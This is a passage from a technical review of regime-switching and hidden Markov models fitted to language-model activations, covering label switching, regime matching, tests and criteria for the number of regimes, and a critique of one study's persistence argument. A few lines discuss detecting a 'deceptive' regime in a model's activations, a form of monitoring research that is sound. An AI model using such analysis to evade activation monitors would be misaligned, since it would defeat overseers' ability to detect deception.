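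$$P(s_t = k \mid s_{t-1} = j,\, z_{t-1}) = Q_{jk}(z_{t-1}).$$

The 2026 paper by Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues proves identifiability for this model. The noise is still normal and the rules analytic, but $f$ can now be any smooth invertible mapping of the state and some extra noise. The other assumptions make up for this freedom:

- In some region of the state space, every regime is more likely than not to continue.
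- For every regime, there is a history in that region in which each step favors that regime over all the others by a minimum factor. All these histories end at the same state. With a persistence of 0.9, the factor is $1.1/0.9$, or about 1.22.
- Every regime has at least one coordinate in which no other regime has more noise. Where regimes tie, the mean that each predicts must lie outside the range spanned by the means of the others.
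- At least one regime has a rule that, around some state, responds to changes in every direction.

The proof relies mainly on the histories with a common endpoint, each of which makes a different regime the most likely. The next observation then has $K$ different distributions, all mixtures of the same $K$ components in different proportions. This gives $K$ equations for $K$ components, and the conditions on the noise rule out other ways of splitting the mixtures.

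If $K$ is known, the data determine the dimension of the state and the state itself, up to an affine transformation. If $K$ is unknown, the proof also requires $Q$ to be analytic. If $Q$ is analytic, the data also determine the rules and the switching probabilities at every state. Differences in noise variances between regimes can again fix the coordinates up to order and scale.

The estimator performs well on data that fit the theory. In simulations with a five-dimensional state, three regimes and state-dependent switching, it recovered the regimes with an average F1 score of 0.986, compared with 0.790 for the earlier model with fixed switching probabilities. Its average error in the probability of staying in a regime was 0.04, compared with 0.20 for the earlier model.

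A second experiment used videos of a ball bouncing in a box, with one regime for each of its four directions of motion. The ball changes direction when it hits a wall, so its position determines the switches. On the observed frames, the recurrent model had an F1 score of 1.000 and the version with fixed switching probabilities scored 0.867. When predicting the regimes in the next 36 frames, they scored 0.932 and 0.362. A model with fixed probabilities can thus segment a recording fairly well but predict upcoming switches poorly. An older recurrent model without any identifiability guarantee scored 0.998 on the observed frames and 0.913 on the later ones, so the guarantee contributed little to recovering the regimes.

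### How the assumptions fit a transformer

**Memory of one step.** The one-step assumption can hold even though attention gives each sentence access to all the preceding text. If the full activation determines the text so far, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved for almost all weights, the distribution of the next activation depends only on the current one. But the current activation then determines the regime too, so the $K$ rules and their switches amount to one complicated rule. The proof for recurrent switching also requires that different histories can end at the same full activation, which is then impossible.

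A vector compressed to ten numbers, however, can't hold a whole text, so different histories can end at nearly the same vector. The regime can carry some of the missing information, but so can any earlier sentence. If sentence 40 uses a quantity defined in sentence 3, a model with only a few lags won't capture the connection.

A researcher can test for longer memory by adding earlier vectors to the rules and checking whether predictions on held-out texts improve. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues did this in the multi-lag paper with recordings from a macaque's visual cortex, and got the best predictions using two previous time steps. But each extra lag adds another matrix per regime, so the test can only include a few lags.

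The theorems allow the probabilities of the regimes to change along a text, but each regime must keep the same rule throughout. An answer that begins by restating a problem and ends with a result may well break this condition. Fitting the early and late parts of the answers separately would show whether the rules differ, but not why, because a slow drift and a larger number of fixed regimes can produce nearly the same data.

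The assumption that switches ignore the state can also be tested. If the current vector helps predict the next regime even when the current regime is known, fixed transition probabilities are wrong and the recurrent model is the better choice.

**Gaussian noise.** A single sampled word can greatly change what a sentence goes on to say, so the next activation may well fall into one of several clumps, and a Gaussian model would tend to count each clump as a regime. Researchers can check this by restarting the network from the same sentence a thousand times and examining the resulting vectors. The fitted model predicts at most $K$ bell curves, centered on the predictions of its $K$ rules. More clumps, or clumps in other places, would be evidence against the model.

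**The observations must preserve the state.** A full activation from one layer may well retain everything that matters. A projection onto ten directions or a learned encoder that compresses the activation usually won't. States that differ only in the discarded directions then look identical, which violates the assumption that $f$ is injective. Similarly, a camera may record where a dancer is but not how fast the dancer is moving. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues note in their work on salsa recordings that a model with one-step memory has trouble learning acceleration.

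Researchers can test this too, because they have the full activations. If the discarded directions help to predict the next compressed vector, the compression has lost part of the state. Choosing a better compression is harder, and the choice can change the regimes completely. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues fitted three regimes to ten years of data on 100 American stocks, using either daily returns or prices. The two inputs contained almost the same information, since the returns were day-to-day differences in log prices. Yet the returns produced regimes of low, medium and high volatility, often short-lived, while the prices produced longer regimes that resembled rising markets and stagnant or falling ones.

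**Assumptions that cannot be checked directly.** The true state is unobserved, so nobody can check directly whether $f$ is piecewise linear or whether the histories that the recurrent theorem needs exist. In the recurrent-switching paper, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues could confirm that these histories existed in their simulations because they had generated the data. They call the difficulty of checking assumptions on real data a fundamental limitation of identifiability theory.

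Even the difference between several regimes and one can depend on an assumption of this kind. Take the rules $0.9z$ and $-0.9z$ again, and let the first apply whenever $z$ is positive and the second whenever it is negative. The result is the single rule

$$z_{t+1} = 0.9\,|z_t| + \varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

An analytic rule can't have the kink at zero, but it can bend very tightly there. One regime with such a bend would fit any real dataset about as well as two regimes with straight lines.

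## Why regime numbers are arbitrary and how regimes are matched

The uniqueness theorems for hidden Markov and Markov-switching models hold only up to relabeling, so the numbers assigned to regimes are arbitrary. This hardly matters for a single fitted model, but it matters when researchers compare fits across random seeds, layers, datasets or networks.

The likelihood of a sequence under a hidden Markov model is a sum over all paths of regimes:

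$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T) = \sum_{s_1,\dots,s_T} \pi_{s_1} f_{s_1}(y_1) \prod_{t=2}^{T} P_{s_{t-1}s_t}\, f_{s_t}(y_t).$$

Exchanging the numbers 1 and 2 everywhere (in the starting probabilities, the emission distributions, and the rows and columns of $P$) reorders the terms of the sum without changing its value. All $K!$ numberings therefore have exactly the same likelihood, and with ten regimes there are about 3.6 million of them. The same argument applies to Markov-switching models. The numbering that expectation-maximization reaches depends on its starting values.

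### Averaging over swapped numbers

Suppose two runs on the same data find the same two regimes but number them differently. Their transition matrices are

$$P^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.05 \\ 0.20 & 0.80 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.80 & 0.20 \\ 0.05 & 0.95 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In both runs, one regime lasts 20 sentences on average and covers 80% of the text, and the other lasts five sentences. A researcher who averages the matrices to reduce noise gets

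$$\bar P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.875 & 0.125 \\ 0.125 & 0.875 \end{pmatrix},$$

in which both regimes last eight sentences and cover half the text. Neither run found anything like this. If the regimes' means are 0 and 2, both averaged means are 1, and with equal variances the averaged model has no distinct regimes left. It even gets the overall mean wrong (1 instead of 0.4).

The numbering can also change within a single Bayesian analysis, which typically draws thousands of parameter settings in proportion to their posterior probability and then averages them. This change from draw to draw, called label switching, can happen when the prior treats all regimes alike. *Dealing with label switching in mixture models* (Stephens, 2000) warns that the resulting averages are often nonsensical. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods and the Label Switching Problem* (Jasra, Holmes and Stephens, 2005) illustrates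 this with measurements of 1,000 crabs that may belong to two subspecies. After averaging, the model's two components had the same mean, and every crab had a probability of about one half of belonging to either.

A numbering that never changes can also be a sign that the search explored too little. Jasra and colleagues simulated data from four well-separated normal distributions and ran a standard sampler for 150,000 steps. It found the right means but visited only one of the 24 equivalent numberings. A sampler that can't reach the other 23 may also miss solutions that differ in more than their numbering. Similarly, starting every fit from the parameters of the previous one would keep the numbers aligned across layers or training checkpoints, but it would also bias the search toward the same regimes.

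Some quantities don't depend on how the regimes are numbered, such as the average persistence, the eigenvalues of the transition matrix, or the probability that two given sentences share a regime. Egidi, Pappadà and colleagues (2015) point out in *Relabelling in Bayesian mixture models by pivotal units* that such quantities don't require relabeling. Harrasse and colleagues use such quantities in their main comparisons between networks, so averaging them over seeds is valid.

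### Ordering the regimes

The simplest remedy is to number the regimes by some property, such as from lowest mean to highest. This works if the regimes clearly differ in that property. In the example of the crossing lines, both regimes have a mean of zero, so ordering them by mean would be random, but ordering them by the coefficient $a$ would work.

Jasra and colleagues show a less obvious failure of ordering. They fitted six normal components to the speeds of 82 galaxies and compared the component means after ordering with those from a relabeling algorithm. For the fifth component, ordering gave a mean of 25,620 km/s and relabeling gave 22,860. The relabeled mean of the fourth component was 22,710, so the two components had almost the same center and were hard to tell apart by their means. They consider it almost impossible to find a suitable constraint in several dimensions. With ten-number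 activation vectors, regimes could be ordered by any of the ten coordinates, but none is guaranteed to separate them all.

Choosing one of several equivalent numberings is an example of what econometricians call normalization. In *Normalization in Econometrics*, Hamilton, Waggoner and Zha (2007) argue that a poor choice can produce distributions with several peaks, confidence intervals split into separate pieces and a misleading picture of the uncertainty. One of their examples is a mixture of two normal distributions with means 1 and −1, where the first has a share of $p = 0.8$ and there are only 50 observations. We could fix the numbering by requiring either $p > 0.5$ or $\mu_1 > \mu_2$.

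Under the first rule, $\mu_1$ is the mean of the more common component. If the data leave some doubt about which component is more common, plausible values of $\mu_1$ lie near 1 and near −1, with a gap in between. $\mu_1$ then looks very uncertain, even though both means may be known quite well. The second rule avoids this problem. Hamilton and colleagues recommend placing the boundary of the allowed parameters where the model loses local identification. This happens at the second rule's boundary, $\mu_1 = \mu_2$, because the two components coincide there and $p$ has no effect on the data. If the means differ, the model is still locally identified at $p = 0.5$, the first rule's boundary.

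Numbering a language model's regimes from most to least common would be risky, because two regimes with shares of 26% and 24% could easily swap numbers between seeds. The researcher might then mistake the swap for instability in "regime 1".

### Relabeling by minimum loss

Stephens's alternative uses the classification of all observations instead of a single parameter. Each posterior draw gives a table with the probability of each regime for each observation. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

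1. Average the tables under the current numberings to get a reference table $Q$.
2. Renumber the regimes in each draw so that its table is as close as possible to $Q$, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{k} p_{ik} \log\frac{p_{ik}}{q_{ik}}.$$

The algorithm repeats these steps until the numberings stop changing. In the crab data, this separated the two components and gave much clearer classifications. The algorithm can stop at a local optimum, so Jasra and colleagues recommend running it from several starting points. *Relabelling Algorithms for Large Dataset Mixture Models* (Zhu and Fan, 2014) found that many methods of this type become too slow or infeasible as datasets grow.

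Relabeling can't separate regimes that the data don't separate. Jasra and colleagues applied the algorithm to the heights of 454 plants of two types. The relabeled components had means of 13.7 and 13.9 cm, and one had a share of 80%, whereas a 1948 analysis had estimated shares of 57% and 43%. They thought the relabeling had worked and had shown that a single component explains the data well enough. Kim and Lindsay propose that labels have a practical meaning in a given sample only if one can build a reasonable confidence set in which every parameter setting gives a different distribution. No such set exists if the plausible settings under one numbering merge with those under another.

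### Matching two fits

To compare two finished fits, researchers usually look for the best one-to-one matching between their regimes. They measure how much each pair of regimes differs, such as by the distance between their means or the number of sentences assigned to only one of them, and choose the matching with the smallest total difference. The Hungarian algorithm finds the exact minimum in roughly $K^3$ steps, without trying all $K!$ permutations.

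The matching procedure always pairs up regimes, even if they don't correspond. Suppose one fit divides 1,000 sentences into regimes A (400), B (300) and C (300), and another splits A in half and merges B with C. The best matching agrees on only 500 sentences, and it pairs either B or C with a half of A, though the two share no sentences. The full table of overlaps would show the split and the merger.

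Even unrelated fits agree to some extent. If two fits each put 70% of sentences in one regime and 10% in each of three others, independently of each other, they agree on 52% of sentences after matching ($0.7^2 + 3 \times 0.1^2$). The adjusted Rand index corrects for this by counting the pairs of sentences that both fits place together or both keep apart, then subtracting the agreement expected by chance. It doesn't need a matching and works when the fits have different numbers of regimes. But the usual chance correction treats sentences as independent, and regimes tend to last for several sentences. A better baseline would shift one fit's labels along the text by a random number of sentences, which preserves the lengths of its segments.

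How well this works depends on what the two fits have in common:

- Fits with different seeds, or at different layers, can label the same sentences, so overlap is the natural basis for matching.
- Fits to different datasets have no sentences in common, but a researcher can apply both models to a third set of texts and compare the labels there.
- Different networks write different answers and represent them in different coordinates. Feeding both networks the same text makes the labels comparable, although the text may then be untypical of at least one of them.

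In all of these cases, regimes with the same number do not necessarily correspond to each other. Harrasse and colleagues found that sentences stating the final answer fell mainly in regime 0 in one network, regime 3 in another and regime 2 in a third.

### Do high matching scores show shared regimes?

Harrasse and colleagues also tested whether regimes carry over between datasets. They trained an encoder on activations from GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and used it unchanged to compress activations from three other datasets. After fitting a separate four-regime model to each dataset, they compared the transition matrices with the score

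$$S_T = 1 - \frac{\lVert T_1 - T_2^{\sigma}\rVert_F}{\sqrt{2K}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the best renumbering and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Among GSM8K, SVAMP (also math word problems) and MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects), every pair scored at least 0.85. MATH-500, which has longer and more complex solutions, matched less well. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the regimes reflect intrinsic properties of the network's reasoning and not surface statistics of the dataset.

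A constructed example shows how little a score of 0.85 implies. Let one four-regime chain stay in its current regime with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.7, and let both switch to each of the other regimes equally often. The matrices differ by 0.1 in the four diagonal entries and by 0.033 in the twelve others, so

$$S_T = 1 - \frac{\sqrt{4(0.1)^2 + 12(0.033)^2}}{\sqrt{8}} \approx 0.92.$$

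The regimes of the first chain could follow the topic, and those of the second could follow sentence length. The score would still be 0.92, because it uses only the transition probabilities.

The problem is the denominator, $\sqrt{2K}$, which is the largest possible distance between two transition matrices. Persistent chains are always much closer together than that. If every regime in both chains has the same staying probability $s$, the score can't fall below $s$, however different the switching patterns are. Two unrelated chains typically score about 0.92 before any matching if their staying probability is 0.8 and the remaining 0.2 of each row is divided at random. For the reasoning-trained networks with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, Harrasse and colleagues report average staying probabilities of about 0.75 to 0.86. The number of regimes varied in those fits, so the figures are only a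 rough guide to the four-regime models. Still, a score of 0.85 is no higher than we would expect from chains that share only their persistence.

The other score compares the regimes' centroids, the average compressed vectors $c_k$ in each regime:

$$S_C = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos\big(c_k,\; R\,c'_{\sigma(k)}\big).$$

$R$ is the rotation that best aligns the two sets. The same three datasets scored at least 0.76. But rotation discards where the centroids are and keeps only their lengths and the angles between them. Suppose the vectors have ten coordinates, and one dataset's four centroids lie along the first four axes and the other's along the next four. Every cosine between the two sets is zero, yet a rotation aligns them perfectly and $S_C$ is 1. Two random sets of four directions in ten dimensions typically score about 0.9. The chance level is lower in fewer dimensions, but choosing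 the best of 24 matchings raises it.

The rotation was unnecessary in this experiment because all the datasets went through the same encoder and so already had the same coordinates. Computing cosines without rotation, after subtracting the overall mean, would be a much stricter test.

Harrasse and colleagues give no chance baseline for either score, though they use a permutation baseline in a different test. For $S_T$, a researcher could keep the staying probabilities, shuffle the other entries within each row, and repeat the matching. With four regimes, there are only 1,296 ways to shuffle a matrix. For $S_C$, they could cut the texts at random into segments as long as the real ones, assign the segments to four groups, and rotate and match the groups' centroids. For a more demanding baseline, they could simulate data from a single-regime model fitted to each dataset and run the whole analysis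 on the simulated data. If the scores were similar, the agreement would not be evidence of regimes. Comparing two halves of the same dataset would show how high the scores can realistically get.

A third comparison by Harrasse and colleagues is more informative because it needs no matching. They found that, among the same three datasets, a model fitted to one dataset predicted activations in another better than a single linear rule fitted to that second dataset. If the regime labels again came from smoothed probabilities, they may account for some of the advantage. A single curved rule shared by all the datasets could also produce this result.

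### What no matching can supply

Even a perfect matching shows only that regime 2 in one fit is regime 4 in another. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (Gao, 2026) proves that if a quantity varies among equivalent parameter settings, a model can't determine it for all true values of the parameters. The number assigned to the deceptive regime varies in this way, so any single answer comes from the normalization.

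Like the regime numbers, the names "honest" and "deceptive" can be swapped without changing the likelihood of any activation sequence, so unlabeled data can't determine which regime should get which name. A researcher who calls the rarer regime "deceptive" is adding an ordering constraint based on the belief that deception is rare. If the network deceived most of the time, this rule would give both regimes the wrong name without making the model fit the data any worse.

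## Choosing the number of regimes

A five-regime model can fit any dataset at least as well as a four-regime model, because the fifth regime can copy one of the others. A better fit is therefore evidence for a fifth regime only if the improvement is larger than chance would produce. Several of the uniqueness theorems show that unlimited data would determine $K$, the number of regimes, but they give no rule for choosing it from, say, 40,000 sentences. *Testing the Number of Regimes in Markov Regime Switching Models* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2018) defines the true $K$ as the smallest number of regimes that can produce the distribution of the data. That number is hard to estimate even when the model family is right.

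### Why the standard test fails

The usual way to compare a model with a larger one that contains it is the likelihood ratio test. A researcher fits both and computes twice the difference between their log-likelihoods,

$$LR = 2(\ell_{K+1} - \ell_K).$$

If the smaller model is true, $LR$ usually follows a chi-square distribution in large samples, with one degree of freedom for each restriction that turns the larger model into the smaller one. This requires the log-likelihood to have a single, roughly quadratic peak near the true parameters, and the true parameters must not lie on the boundary of their allowed range.

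Suppose we have one number per sentence, all from a single regime with normally distributed values, and we fit two regimes. The larger model has two means, two variances and two switching probabilities. If the two regimes have the same mean and variance, the switching probabilities have no effect on the data, so the likelihood has a flat ridge instead of a peak. The model also reduces to one regime if the chain never enters regime 2, in which case regime 2's mean and variance have no effect. Statisticians call this the Davies problem, after Robert Davies, who studied parameters that exist only under the alternative hypothesis. Even the degrees of freedom for a likelihood-ratio test are unclear, because equal means and variances impose two restrictions, an unreachable regime 2 imposes one, and the models differ by four parameters.

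An unreachable regime also means that the probability of switching into it is zero, the lowest allowed value. The estimate can then be too high but not too low, and the chi-square result holds only if it can err in both directions.

The third problem is that the data barely respond to small differences between regimes. If we move the two means slightly apart and keep their weighted average fixed, the first-order effects on the density cancel. The slope of the log-likelihood in that direction is zero for every dataset, which makes the Fisher information matrix singular. (This matrix measures how precisely the data determine the parameters.) Normal distributions make matters worse because their density $f$ satisfies

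$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial \mu^2} = 2\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \sigma^2}.$$

The second-order effect of separating the means therefore looks exactly like a larger variance, and a single regime can have a larger variance too.

When we test $K$ regimes against $K+1$, the extra regime could come from splitting any of the $K$, so these problems arise once for each regime. Kasahara and Shimotsu prove that, in large samples, $LR$ is distributed like the largest of $K$ random variables, one for each possible split.

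### Tests of one regime against two

The econometrician Bruce Hansen proposed the first valid test in 1992. Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour (2024) describe it and its successors in *MSTest*, a guide to their software for such tests. Hansen treated the likelihood ratio as a random function of the undefined parameters and derived a bound on the distribution of its maximum. The test can be conservative, so it may miss a second regime, and it needs a grid search that quickly takes more computation as more parameters switch between regimes. In 1998 René Garcia reduced the search to the transition probabilities alone. But his derivation assumes a form for the limiting distribution that, according to earlier work by Hansen and by Andrews and Ploberger, can't be assumed for Markov-switching models.

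Cho and White addressed the boundary problem in 2007 by ignoring the order of the regimes and testing for a two-component mixture. Carter and Steigerwald objected in 2012 that the resulting estimates may converge to the wrong values when each observation depends on the previous one and the model includes that dependence. Cho and White had by then acknowledged this limitation. Both conditions usually hold for activations, so the objection matters here.

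The test by Carrasco, Hu and Ploberger (2014) takes much less computation because it only requires fitting the one-regime model. It checks whether that model's errors show the pattern that changing parameters would produce. Qu and Zhuo (2021) derived the limiting distribution of $LR$ itself, provided that $\lambda$, the sum of the two staying probabilities minus 1, is at least some fixed positive number. They also found that the distribution depends on which parameters can switch, so there is no single table of critical values.

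### Simulating the null distribution

Kasahara and Shimotsu avoid tables altogether with a parametric bootstrap. To test four regimes against five, a researcher would

1. fit both models to the real data and compute $LR$;
2. use the fitted four-regime model to simulate many artificial datasets of the same size;
3. fit both models to each artificial dataset and compute its $LR$;
4. take as the p-value the share of artificial datasets whose $LR$ exceeds the real one.

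If only 3% of the artificial datasets show an improvement this large, such an improvement would be unusual with four regimes, and the test rejects four at the 5% level. For language-model data, each artificial dataset should consist of separate answers with the same lengths as the real ones.

The procedure is simple but slow. Kasahara and Shimotsu used 199 artificial datasets in their simulations. With ten random starts for each model on each dataset, including the real one, a single comparison takes 4,000 fits. Using more starts for the real data than for the artificial data would bias the test toward extra regimes, because a more thorough search finds a better five-regime fit.

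Maximum likelihood estimation also requires limits on the parameters. If a regime with a normal distribution is centered on a single observation, the likelihood grows without bound as the regime's variance approaches zero. Kasahara and Shimotsu therefore keep each regime's standard deviation above 1% of the one-regime estimate. Harrasse and colleagues add 0.0001 to the diagonal of every covariance matrix, which has a similar effect. Transition probabilities need limits too. In their application to economic data, Kasahara and Shimotsu keep them at or above 0.05, so no regime can last more than 20 steps on average. That minimum would be too high for a deceptive mode that might last for a whole answer.

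Kasahara and Shimotsu prove that the bootstrap works in large samples for testing one regime against two. They say the extension to more regimes is straightforward but omit it. In their simulations, the test of two regimes against three rejected a true null about as often as it should. However, their limiting distributions for regimes with normally distributed data cover only one number per time step, and compressed activations usually have several.

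Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour describe Monte Carlo tests that also work for vectors and for several extra regimes at once. The local version resembles the bootstrap but calculates the p-value from the rank of the real $LR$ among the simulated ones. If the real $LR$ is at least as large as 97 of 99 simulated values, the p-value is $(100-97)/100 = 0.03$. The maximized version repeats this for all parameter settings of the smaller model and reports the largest p-value. It keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level in samples of any size if the smaller model belongs to the right family.

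That guarantee is hard to use with activations. A single linear regime for vectors of ten numbers has 165 parameters, and searching all their possible values with 99 simulations at each point is infeasible. Searching only near the estimated values takes less computation, but the guarantee then holds only in large samples. The MSTest software also allows only the mean and variance to switch between regimes, so a researcher testing for regimes with different dynamics would have to write a new version.

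### How different regimes must be

Tests can detect a second regime only if it differs enough from the first. In most statistical problems, the smallest detectable difference shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of observations, so halving it takes four times the data. Kasahara and Shimotsu show that for regimes with normally distributed observations, this difference can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/8}$. Halving the detectable gap between two means then takes $2^8 = 256$ times the data. For $n = 40{,}000$, $n^{-1/8}$ is about 0.27, compared with 0.005 for $n^{-1/2}$. These figures leave out constant factors, which the theory doesn't specify.

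The exponent comes from the cancellations described above. If the means differ by $\delta$, the first-order effect cancels, and a single regime with a larger variance can reproduce the effect of order $\delta^2$. The effect of order $\delta^3$ is skewness, which vanishes if, for example, the regimes are equally common and have equal variances. The remaining effect is then a slight flattening of the bell curve, of order $\delta^4$. Random error is of order $n^{-1/2}$, so the flattening becomes visible when $\delta^4$ is about $n^{-1/2}$, or $\delta$ is about $n^{-1/8}$.

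This worst case occurs only when $\lambda$ is close to zero, so that knowing the current regime barely helps predict the next. When regimes persist, neighboring observations also have a correlation of order $\delta^2$. The detectable gap then shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

An example with 40,000 sentences and two equally common regimes, each with a variance of 1, gives a rough idea of the constants. If the regimes don't persist, the flattening equals one standard error when the means are about 0.7 apart. With a persistence of 0.9, the correlation between neighboring sentences equals one standard error when the means are only 0.16 apart.

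The tests differ in how they handle the hard case of nearly memoryless regimes. The test by Carrasco and colleagues has no power against them, and Qu and Zhuo's assumptions exclude them. The bootstrap test can detect them, but only at the slow rate. In simulations with 500 observations, Kasahara and Shimotsu found that Cho and White's mixture test did better than their own when regimes were chosen by a fair coin. As $\lambda$ moved away from zero, the mixture test lost power and Kasahara and Shimotsu's test gained it.

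### BIC and its alternatives

Most studies of activations choose $K$ with a penalty instead of a test. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, is

$$\mathrm{BIC}(K) = -2\,\ell_K + p_K \log n,$$

where $p_K$ is the number of parameters, and the researcher picks the $K$ with the lowest value. For a switching linear model with $d$ numbers per vector, Harrasse and colleagues count

$$p_K = K(K-1) + K\left(d^2 + d + \frac{d(d+1)}{2}\right).$$

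The first term counts the transition probabilities. The terms in the bracket count the entries of $A_k$, $b_k$ and $\Sigma_k$, so the total grows roughly with the square of the dimension. With 40,000 sentences, a fifth regime has to raise the log-likelihood by the following amounts before BIC accepts it:

| Numbers per vector | Parameters with four regimes | Added by a fifth | Required gain per sentence |
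|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 | 17 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 672 | 173 | 0.023 |
| 50 | 15,312 | 3,833 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 60,612 | 15,158 | 2.0 |

So the chosen $K$ can depend on how far the researcher compressed the activations. It also depends on the amount of text. With ten numbers per vector and 400,000 sentences, the gain required for an extra regime falls from 0.023 to 0.003 per sentence. Harrasse and colleagues report that BIC selects more regimes for reasoning-trained networks than for their base versions. Reasoning-trained networks tend to write longer answers, which by itself lowers the required gain. Using the same number of sentences from both kinds of network would remove this effect.

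The usual derivation of BIC's penalty assumes that the likelihood has a single, roughly quadratic peak, which it lacks when the model has too many regimes. A proof that BIC finds the true $K$ therefore needs a different argument. Christine Keribin gave one in 2000 for certain mixtures of independent observations. For Markov-switching models, Kasahara and Shimotsu knew of no such proof in 2018, either for BIC or for the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which replaces $\log n$ with 2 in the penalty. The choice of method can greatly change the result. For one model of American economic growth, Kasahara and Shimotsu's test selected four regimes, AIC three and BIC one.

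Another approach is to test one regime against two, then two against three, and so on until a test fails to reject. This isn't guaranteed to find the true $K$ either, because at a fixed 5% level, about one in twenty of the test sequences that reach the true $K$ will go past it, however much data there is.

The integrated completed likelihood, which Biernacki, Celeux and Govaert proposed in 2000, also penalizes uncertain labels. In one common version it adds to BIC twice the entropy of the regime assignments, which for a mixture is

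$$-\sum_{t}\sum_{k} \gamma_{tk}\log\gamma_{tk},$$

where $\gamma_{tk}$ is the probability that sentence $t$ is in regime $k$. This criterion can reject a true regime forever. Consider again the mixture of two equally common normal distributions with means 0 and 2 and variance 1. Fitting two regimes instead of one raises the log-likelihood by only about 0.01 per sentence, so BIC starts to prefer two at roughly a thousand sentences. But the labels have an entropy of about 0.36 per sentence. Both amounts grow in proportion to the number of sentences, so the integrated completed likelihood always prefers one regime. It counts the regimes that one can tell apart, which may well be the more useful number for someone who wants to label individual sentences.

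Held-out likelihood needs no penalty for extra parameters. The researcher fits each model to some of the answers and computes the probability it assigns to the rest. Whole answers are held out, rather than single sentences, because neighboring sentences carry much of the same information. For any fitted model, the average held-out log-likelihood is an unbiased estimate of how well it predicts new answers of the same kind. With enough data, this rules out too small a $K$, since missing regimes lower the log-likelihood by a fixed amount per sentence. It is much worse at ruling out too large a $K$. A model with a surplus regime that copies another can predict exactly as well as one without it, so the only loss comes from estimating the extra parameters, and that loss shrinks as the data grow.

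A Bayesian can also give $K$ a prior distribution. Miller and Harrison (2015), in *Mixture Models with a Prior on the Number of Components*, explain that for independent observations the posterior then concentrates on the true number for almost all parameter values. A popular alternative, the Dirichlet process mixture, assumes infinitely many components, and the number that the data occupy serves as the estimate. This estimate typically doesn't converge to the true number. In Miller and Harrison's simulations with three normal components, the Dirichlet process mixture tended to include tiny extra clusters. They add that any estimate of the number of components is meaningful only to the extent that the assumed component distributions are correct.

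### Does a drop in persistence reveal the true number?

Harrasse and colleagues propose a sudden fall in persistence as another sign that $K$ is too large. Their argument starts from a theorem about a true model with $K^*$ regimes in which regime $r$ is replaced by several clones that share its $A$, $b$ and $\Sigma$. The chain enters and leaves the group of clones exactly as it entered and left regime $r$. While it stays in the group, a separate transition matrix $Q$ determines which clone comes next.

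The clones all produce the same kind of data, so the distribution of the activations doesn't change. But moving from one clone to another now counts as a switch. Persistence, averaged over all sentences, falls by

$$\pi_r\,P_{rr}\,(1-\bar\delta),$$

where $\pi_r$ is the share of sentences in regime $r$, $P_{rr}$ is its staying probability, and $\bar\delta$ is the average probability under $Q$ of staying with the same clone. Suppose there are two equally common regimes with a persistence of 0.9, and we split the second into two evenly mixed clones. The result is the transition matrix from the earlier example of on-task and off-task sentences,

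$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.05 & 0.05 \\ 0.1 & 0.45 & 0.45 \\ 0.1 & 0.45 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Persistence falls by $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.225$, from 0.9 to 0.675, even though the data have not changed.

Harrasse and colleagues infer that persistence should be stable up to $K^*$ and can fall sharply at $K^*+1$, where clones first become possible. They think this explains a "sharp empirical cliff" in their fits. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support using the cliff to find $K^*$.

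A surplus regime need not lower persistence noticeably. If each clone continues with probability 0.99 while the chain stays in the group, persistence in the example falls only to 0.8955. If the clones mix freely but one of them gets 1% of the regime's sentences, it falls to 0.891. Harrasse and colleagues note that the equivalent solutions cover a whole range of persistence values, and argue that expectation-maximization won't converge exactly to the one with no drop. They are probably right, but it can converge to a solution close to that one. With a finite dataset, the best fit isn't an exact clone, because the surplus regime will adapt to chance patterns in the data. The theorem doesn't establish how persistent those patterns are.

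Persistence can also fall before $K$ exceeds the true number of regimes. The proof that persistence is identified assumes that $K$ is known and correct, so it doesn't cover fits with too few regimes. Suppose the matrix above describes three real regimes with different dynamics, such as stating the problem, calculating and checking, and the network often alternates between the last two. If calculating and checking resemble each other, a two-regime fit will probably merge them and give a persistence of about 0.9, while the correct three-regime fit gives 0.675. Persistence then drops sharply at the true number of regimes, and anyone who chose the last $K$ before the drop would conclude that there are two.

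The size of the drop also depends on how persistence is defined. Harrasse and colleagues define it as the share of neighboring sentences with the same inferred regime, but they also report the average diagonal entry of the transition matrix. In the clone example, the average diagonal entry falls to 0.6, but the share of neighboring sentences in the same regime may hardly fall at all, because each sentence is assigned to its most probable regime. If one clone is even slightly more common than the other, it gets all the sentences that fit both.

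BIC deals with exact clones more directly, since they add parameters without raising the likelihood. Researchers who want to use the sharp drop in persistence to choose the number of regimes could at least calibrate it. They could simulate data from a fitted model with a known number of regimes, refit the model to that data, and check whether persistence drops at the right number.

The theorem does show that comparing persistence between networks is risky when $K$ is fixed. Harrasse and colleagues compared base and reasoning-trained versions of networks with five regimes, using only math problems that both versions had solved. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen network, the average staying probability was 0.71 in the base version and 0.90 in the reasoning-trained one. But in their main analysis of the same benchmark, where $K$ could vary, the effective number of regimes was 3.6 for the base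 version and 6.6 for the reasoning-trained one. Five regimes may therefore be too many for the base version, which can lower persistence through clones, and too few for the reasoning-trained version, which raises it by merging regimes. In the main analysis, the base version had the higher average staying probability, 0.81 compared with 0.75. The two analyses used different sets of problems, so the choice of $K$ may not fully explain the reversal.

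## How a wrong model creates regimes

The methods for choosing the number of regimes all assume that the family of models being fitted contains the process that generated the data. Activations are unlikely to follow any such family exactly. When they don't, the number chosen depends on both the data and what the researcher allows within a single regime.

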